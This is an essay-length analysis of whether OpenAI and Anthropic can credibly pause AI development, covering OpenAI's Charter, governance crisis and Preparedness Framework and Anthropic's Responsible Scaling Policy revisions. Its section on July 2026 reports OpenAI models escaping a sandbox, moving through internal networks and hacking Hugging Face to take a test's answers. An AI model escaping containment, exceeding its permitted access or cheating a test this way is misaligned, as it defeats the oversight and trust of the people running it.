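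Founding a careful lab reduces the overall risk only if the benefit of its possibly winning the race outweighs the danger it adds by making other labs hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winning lab determines what happens, and that an existing lab would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful new lab a 10% chance. If the new lab has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if its arrival makes every lab hurry and adds three percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 20.5%, slightly higher than if the new lab had never been founded.

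The argument is weaker still if winning the race doesn't stop the other lab from building dangerous systems. Suppose the new lab and one existing lab both build them, with a 10% chance of failure at the new lab and 20% at the existing one, and a failure at either is enough for a disaster. If their failures are independent, the total risk is 1 - 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% without the new lab. If the new lab would fail only in cases where the existing lab fails too, the risk stays at 20%. To lower the total risk in either case, the new lab has to make the existing lab safer as well. In the first case, it would have to cut the existing lab's risk to about 11% just to bring the total back to 20%. So the founders' case depends heavily on the new lab making other labs safer through norms, shared research and influence over governments, or on it using its own AI to protect people from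 other labs' AI.

Founders may also be wrong to think they are more careful than their competitors. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, although Shane Legg, a founder of Google's DeepMind, had worried about superintelligence for years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk later started a competitor of his own. They cannot all have been right that they were the most careful, and people who overestimate their own caution are especially likely to start a lab. Some of these judgements may still be right. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, felt better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors', and felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. But he said he was less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

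A comparison of how careful labs are can be accurate when a new lab is founded and later go out of date. The new lab's caution matters most when it builds something dangerous, after years of competition.

The argument also holds only if the lab can change strategy. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, a careless lab would do almost as well as a careful one. In the pessimistic scenario both would fail, so a careful lab is useful only if it helps bring about a halt. But the founders' reason for entering the race is also a reason to stay in it. Whenever they consider stopping, they will probably still think their rivals are less careful, and can tell themselves again that it is better for them to build AI than to leave it to those rivals.

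Two of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever and Brockman, saw a similar danger in September 2017, while they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that he would initially control. Musk said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote to him that they feared he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was really on track to build AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual".

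Sutskever and Brockman also criticised their own conduct in the letter. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk about control, although OpenAI's mission page stated at around that time that its staff worked towards the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". The day before they sent the letter, they had been considering making their final commitment to the deal. Musk broke off the talks within minutes of receiving it, and OpenAI remained a non-profit for another year and a half.

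## What became of OpenAI's freedom to change course?

For its first three years OpenAI had no investors to repay and almost nothing to sell, so its directors could have closed it or handed its work to another laboratory. But closing it would have achieved very little, because Google was far ahead and would have carried on. OpenAI's later decisions made stopping much more expensive, but also made the company important enough that stopping would matter.

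### The promise to step aside

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

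In Schelling's terms, this promise was a commitment to stopping, and a careful rival that believed it would have had less reason to hurry. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals shared its values, and the promise did not cover a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither has reached the typical trigger, a better-than-even chance, so both keep going, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if the two are independent. OpenAI had also promised to help only a careful leader, so the promise did not apply if a careless rival was ahead.

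Keeping the promise would have required little sacrifice in 2018. OpenAI's researchers would have had to give up an ambition, but no shareholder would have seen the company's main asset go to a competitor.

### Capped profits and Microsoft

Donations fell far short of the billions that OpenAI expected to need. In March 2019 it therefore set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investment and give staff a financial stake. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

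On paper, OpenAI had taken investors' money and kept the right to act against their financial interests. But the cap on their returns was a weak restraint, because an investor with a $10 million stake had the same reason as any other shareholder to want more profit until that stake was worth $1 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. It became OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier and its preferred partner for selling products based on its models, and by 2023 it had promised about $13 billion in total. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, so in principle the directors could still deny Microsoft access to later technology.

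After 2019, OpenAI could no longer stop without other people losing money. In exchange, it got the computers it used to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI described the Charter's promise and the cap on returns as ways to keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome. Without a cap, it wrote, it might be tempted to release something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". It also said that the non-profit could override the company's commercial interests.

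### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who owned no part of it. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day.

By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory of their own. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The staff also had money at stake, because Altman's removal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday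 the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

People who think the structure failed can point out that these directors had about as much formal independence as anyone could give them. They had a majority, most of them had no shares, and their duty was to the mission. Yet they reversed their decision within a week. Microsoft already had a licence to the technology and owned the computers. If it had also hired the staff, it could have continued the research without a Charter or a cap on profits. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the work to Microsoft instead of stopping it, so even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to give in.

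Others think the directors lost because they gave the staff almost no reasons for removing Altman. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry, without warning important people or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner later gave a much fuller account, which employees had not heard when they signed the letter. She said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misled it about the company's safety processes.

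A better explanation from the board would probably have divided the staff, but Microsoft's offer and the pending share sale would have remained. The episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a board ordered a pause, because these directors were trying to replace a popular chief executive, not halt a dangerous model. A board that stopped one training run and published its evidence would be asking much less of its employees, who could keep their jobs, their boss and most of their shares' value. Toner and McCauley blamed OpenAI's structure, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had some interest in that conclusion, since they would otherwise be at fault themselves.

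In the same few days, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles and that the talks went no further. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival's project. The directors held the talks because they had just removed the chief executive, without any finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

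The crisis left the non-profit's legal powers unchanged. But every later director would know that using them against the chief executive could mean losing the staff, and Altman now had good reason to think the staff would back him.

### The attempt to end non-profit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December it announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would own shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that its competitors were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares.

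OpenAI has defended most of its changes since 2018 by arguing that it cannot pursue its mission without being at the frontier, and cannot be at the frontier without capital. The second claim is hard to dispute. Everything that donors gave OpenAI would have covered less than a third of what Anthropic, then a much smaller company, spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In support of the first claim, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a poorer OpenAI would have been free to stop but would have had less to contribute, and less reason to think others would follow its example.

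OpenAI needed capital, but later events suggest that it had overstated what investors required in return. Former employees and others objected to the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit, were examining it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The Japanese company SoftBank had agreed that spring to lead a $40 billion investment, with the right to halve it if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank still went ahead. Investors evidently would accept non-profit control, though they did get their ordinary shares, because the restructuring abolished the cap on returns.

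OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI gained some freedom, since it no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing. But its directors could no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring that AGI had arrived. An independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI.

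It is less clear whether OpenAI has dropped its promise to step aside. The principles it published in April 2026 left the promise out, but the Charter was still on its website in June, with the promise in it. Euronews reported that Altman had written earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. This could be a sincere reason for dropping the promise, because stepping aside for one project and helping it win would give that project the ring. It is also a convenient belief for a company that sells AI to as many people as possible. Either way, a rival could no longer count on OpenAI to step aside.

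### A promise to pause

By then OpenAI had made a different promise, which did not depend on what rivals did. It first published its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in the summer of 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

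In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end.

OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

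OpenAI's commitment to halt development is weaker than it seems. Read literally, it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the standards, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI listed detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, so outsiders could not have known in advance what would end a halt. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but it would have to overrule a chief executive whom an earlier board had failed to remove.

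OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To use this exception, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's model lacks comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not cite the exception in the framework's first serious test.

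### The test in July 2026

That month several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had just released, and of a more capable research prototype. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and switched off the usual monitoring. The environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the software that let them install packages, then moved through OpenAI's network to a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Using stolen passwords and further unknown flaws, they ran their own code on its servers and took the answers from its database.

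Nolan (2026) reported that week in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several experts thought this met the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that the definition was met on a plain reading, but pointed out that nobody knew whether the flaws the models had used covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was carrying out a thorough review.

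The experts had a good case, particularly on the second definition, which does not mention severity levels. The models received a narrow goal and planned the attack themselves. OpenAI could reply that the targets were not hardened enough, that the strategy was not new, or that several models had done together what none could do alone. It could not use the reduced refusals as a defense, because under the framework it assesses what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses. It also did not matter that the prototype was never meant for release.

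OpenAI never announced that the July models had reached Critical. It had rated Sol as High, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model that had taken no part in the attack, was Critical. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

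OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed other pauses. Right after the incident, OpenAI had blocked its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

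*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It continued working on products for customers throughout the pause.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and called it the first model the company had designated at that level, which implies that the July prototype was not. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and turned them into a way to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI also reported that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. In tests based on the July attack, Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time,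 and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first said the model might be Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt further development". If it means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI broke the promise, because some training of Astra continued after 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had already defined stricter controls by then and stopped whatever failed to meet them, which fits the literal wording. That answer is less convincing for the July models, since OpenAI took weeks to define those controls and did not publicly explain in that time why the prototype fell short of Critical. Shutting down the prototype did end its development, whatever its rating.

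The pause is evidence that a lab with investors and competitors can sometimes stop. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and accepted a lasting increase in costs, though no law or regulator required it to. But the pause probably set it back only modestly. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Favaro and Clark reported, a complete two-week standstill would leave a lab's AI completing tasks about 8% shorter than it otherwise could, and OpenAI's standstill was only partial. An embarrassing attack on another company had also given OpenAI commercial reasons to tighten security. The episode is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for six months over a danger that customers and the public could not see.

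OpenAI is now changing the promise. In its 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the old text dated from 2023. There are good reasons to revise rules written before such models existed, and the new ones could be stricter. But OpenAI is setting them with a Critical model already on sale, so it knows what it would give up under a strict rule. It is also unclear who at OpenAI will apply the new rules. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the attack, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the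 team still exists.

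## What became of Anthropic's freedom to change course?

Anthropic set out conditions for a pause three months before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 described capabilities that would oblige it to stop and the safeguards it would need before continuing. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the research institute GovAI, that no company had published such a policy before and that eleven others have since done so. The policy was in effect a plan, made in advance, for changing strategy. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's central promise, which it had never had to act on.

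### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modelled the policy on the American biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) defined similar AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems, such as a chess program, that plainly cannot cause a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to be much more help than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks it would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help.

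Each level required safeguards for releasing a model and for possessing one, since a dangerous model might be stolen or might escape during internal use. At ASL-3, Anthropic needed security that would probably defeat criminals and would make theft expensive even for a state. Anthropic would keep a model from customers if the safeguards for release weren't ready, and would stop training if the security wasn't ready. It left the levels above ASL-3 undefined, but promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

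Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did. Williams and Freund found one narrow exception in the policy, for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally.

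Over the next two years Anthropic loosened the policy several times. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Frontier labs are often only months apart, so this exception could have covered almost any threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below.

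In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from outsiders who tricked the model than from the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just when failing to meet it would have meant a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

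The promise did change how the company acted. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Getting them to work required many departments, most of which had other priorities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very much like the RSP. For the promise to have this effect, staff only had to believe that missing the standard would harm or embarrass the company.

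### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptably low. Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels. For each dangerous capability, it now listed what it planned to do regardless of what its rivals did, and separately what it thought every frontier lab should do.

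| If AI systems can… | Anthropic plans, on its own, to… | It recommends that every frontier lab… |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state hackers |
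| carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | make a strong argument that its AI systems won't do this |
| automate or dramatically speed up AI research | do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its models more thoroughly | make a strong argument that no user, insider or AI system could cause a catastrophe |

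Anthropic wrote of the recommendations in the last column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It did not weaken any protection already in use. But the middle and last columns differ greatly in the last row, which covers the capability most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement. A lab could do everything in the middle column and still be unable to argue that its models were safe.

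Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In a race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic now continues by default, whereas the old policy required it to stop unless it could justify continuing.

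Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its riskiest internal models as well as its public ones and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, a justification it had rejected in 2023.

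### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The announcement also gave other reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had planned to use that evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act. But its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.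 Some of the safeguards that higher levels might require were also beyond what any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who had held the OpenAI board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. He argued that the old promise distorted how the company judged its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could do extreme damage to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be good enough.

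This is a serious objection to any promise of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that admits its model is dangerous has a 50% chance of pausing if it has promised to, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Suppose too that the promise makes the lab less willing to admit the danger, so the chance that it does falls from 90% to 40%. The overall chance of a pause is then 20% with the promise and 18% without, so the promise achieves almost nothing and makes the lab's risk assessments less trustworthy. If the chance of admitting the danger falls only to 70%, the promise nearly doubles the chance of a pause, to 35%. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If he is right, the distortion had so far been small, which weakens his case for dropping the promise, though he expected the distortion to grow as the thresholds came closer.

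He also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably be a mistake. Some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, and the public would not yet find the evidence convincing, so Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He accepted that stopping alone might be right in some future circumstances, and said he had described them in a private document. The document could help Anthropic recognise those circumstances, but rivals cannot respond to a commitment they cannot see, as Schelling pointed out about the house buyer's bet.

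### Whether it broke its word

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they thought the change made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting such a risk in a report will not cause the outcry that breaking a promise would. They added that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

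The list leaves out a smaller promise, such as one to pause for a fixed period after a threshold is crossed and publish the evidence. Anthropic would have given up some of its lead without committing to stop for years, and outsiders could have checked whether it complied.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the promise than to break it later, but held that it had still broken its word to people who had relied on it. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and rebuked him for missing them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.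 Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that he and others had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Because the policy was voluntary, only the anger of people who had believed in it could hold the company to it. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening commitments. But a company in a race usually has a good argument for continuing, and if everyone judged revisions this way, that argument would be enough to let it abandon any promise to pause.

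Mowshowitz also saw a pattern in how people came to trust Anthropic. In the company's early years, employees reassured people that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, some of its defenders said it had never promised not to. People who had accepted the first assurance then trusted the RSP. Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic to release its models more or less regardless of what safeguards are available, unless doing so is obviously a terrible idea. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause.

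### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic kept two conditions under which it would delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

- **Anthropic has a lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
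- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic would delay in the first case only if it could not make the safety argument, so a delay requires both a lead and an unresolved danger. Even then, the condition never requires Anthropic to delay so long that it loses its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead, needs eight months to fix a dangerous fault, and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. It would pause for four months and then be free to resume with the fault half repaired.

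Neither condition applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. The conditions are also hard to verify. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He thought both the benefits and the drawbacks of these commitments were small.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the promise to pause. In April it stated that it might also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but doesn't specify what would trigger this. Later in April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced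 the group of employees who must see the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

### The threshold of November 2026

Most of the redrafting concerned the threshold at which AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. In February, Anthropic set this at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

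Twice the normal pace is a demanding standard because progress multiplies. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would fit in two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic also excluded cases where progress stays constant only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the papers for its share listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), who reported this in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic explained that it had looked at how fast it was progressing overall and at the models it expected to build, and that its observations of existing models were not the basis for the decision. A day earlier it had written that its newest released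 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

Relying on forecasts makes sense when measurements arrive late, and Anthropic admitted in the same papers that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. In August it had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Outsiders cannot check the November decision in the same way, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it or said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

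Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to try new kinds of security, and to test its models' goals and safeguards more thoroughly. An outside reviewer must also see the full version of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers models past the threshold. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay if it has a lead could apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

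The consequences might have been very different under the old policy. Williams and Freund note that the February threshold used Anthropic's earlier working definition of AI R&D-5, one of the capabilities for which it had expected to need security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time "except by either pausing AI development (potentially for years)" or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached a later version of the threshold that would have tested it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had rewritten the definition twice since February and, under the old policy, could have used the exception for careless rivals.

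### The models it held back

Anthropic has twice kept a model from the public when no written rule required it to. In 2022 it withheld the original Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. It had no customers at the time, so it gave up a chance to be first but lost no existing income. The episode shows restraint, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to think that holding back a technology would not delay its release by others for long.

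In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations in Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start repairing software flaws before attackers had anything similar. By then it had real sales to lose. Williams and Freund had noted that version 3.0 dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, so Anthropic was responding to a danger that its list of thresholds did not include. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can use its judgement to act on a problem that a fixed rule would not have covered.

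Anthropic kept building more capable models after both decisions, so neither was the kind of pause the RSP once promised. By November it had released Mythos 5.2. A lab can also use a model in its own research while keeping it from customers, so withholding a release may protect the public from misuse without slowing the race. These cases are good evidence that Anthropic will delay a product for safety, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop training.

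### Lost, given up or never credible?

Anthropic's founders can still order a pause, and OpenAI's partial halt that summer showed that a lab can stop some training without collapsing. But Anthropic knowingly gave up a promise that made continuing embarrassing. Karnofsky wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he wanted to change the policy well before the last possible moment.

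The promise had some credibility while it lasted. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that it would one day force a pause, and it made the company work hard on safeguards. But Karnofsky, who had helped devise such policies in 2023, said that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and he did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Anthropic was therefore probably always less willing to stop than outsiders supposed.

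The reasons for withdrawing it also raise a doubt about the original plan. Karnofsky said the poor prospects for regulation were not new, and Anthropic has had competitors since its founding. If having a careless rival close behind rules out stopping alone, Anthropic has seldom been able to stop alone, and may not be able to again unless it pulls well ahead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the company had made a U-turn. He may be more right about the U-turn than his critics allow, since the founders joined the race because they expected it to go on without them.

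Anthropic's plans also treat the threshold as a goal. In its listing papers, as Mowshowitz reads them, the company presents recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which it had organised. The statement's main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the signatories called it "not a safe AI company". The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers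 to people who want AI to advance faster, so the count doesn't measure support for a pause.

Anthropic's published reply to the criticism about pausing, given in February, is that stopping alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace. That is a reason to stay near the frontier, but a weaker reason to try to reach self-improving AI first, because a lab that wanted only to keep doing relevant research and have a say in the rules could follow a few months behind.

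## How tightly do revenue and compute contracts bind a lab?

OpenAI kept serving customers throughout its partial pause in the summer of 2026, so the pause did not show whether a lab could afford a longer or more complete halt. The best evidence on that is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 and amended in November, which shows what the company earns, how much cash it has and what it has promised to pay for compute.

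### From training costs to long contracts

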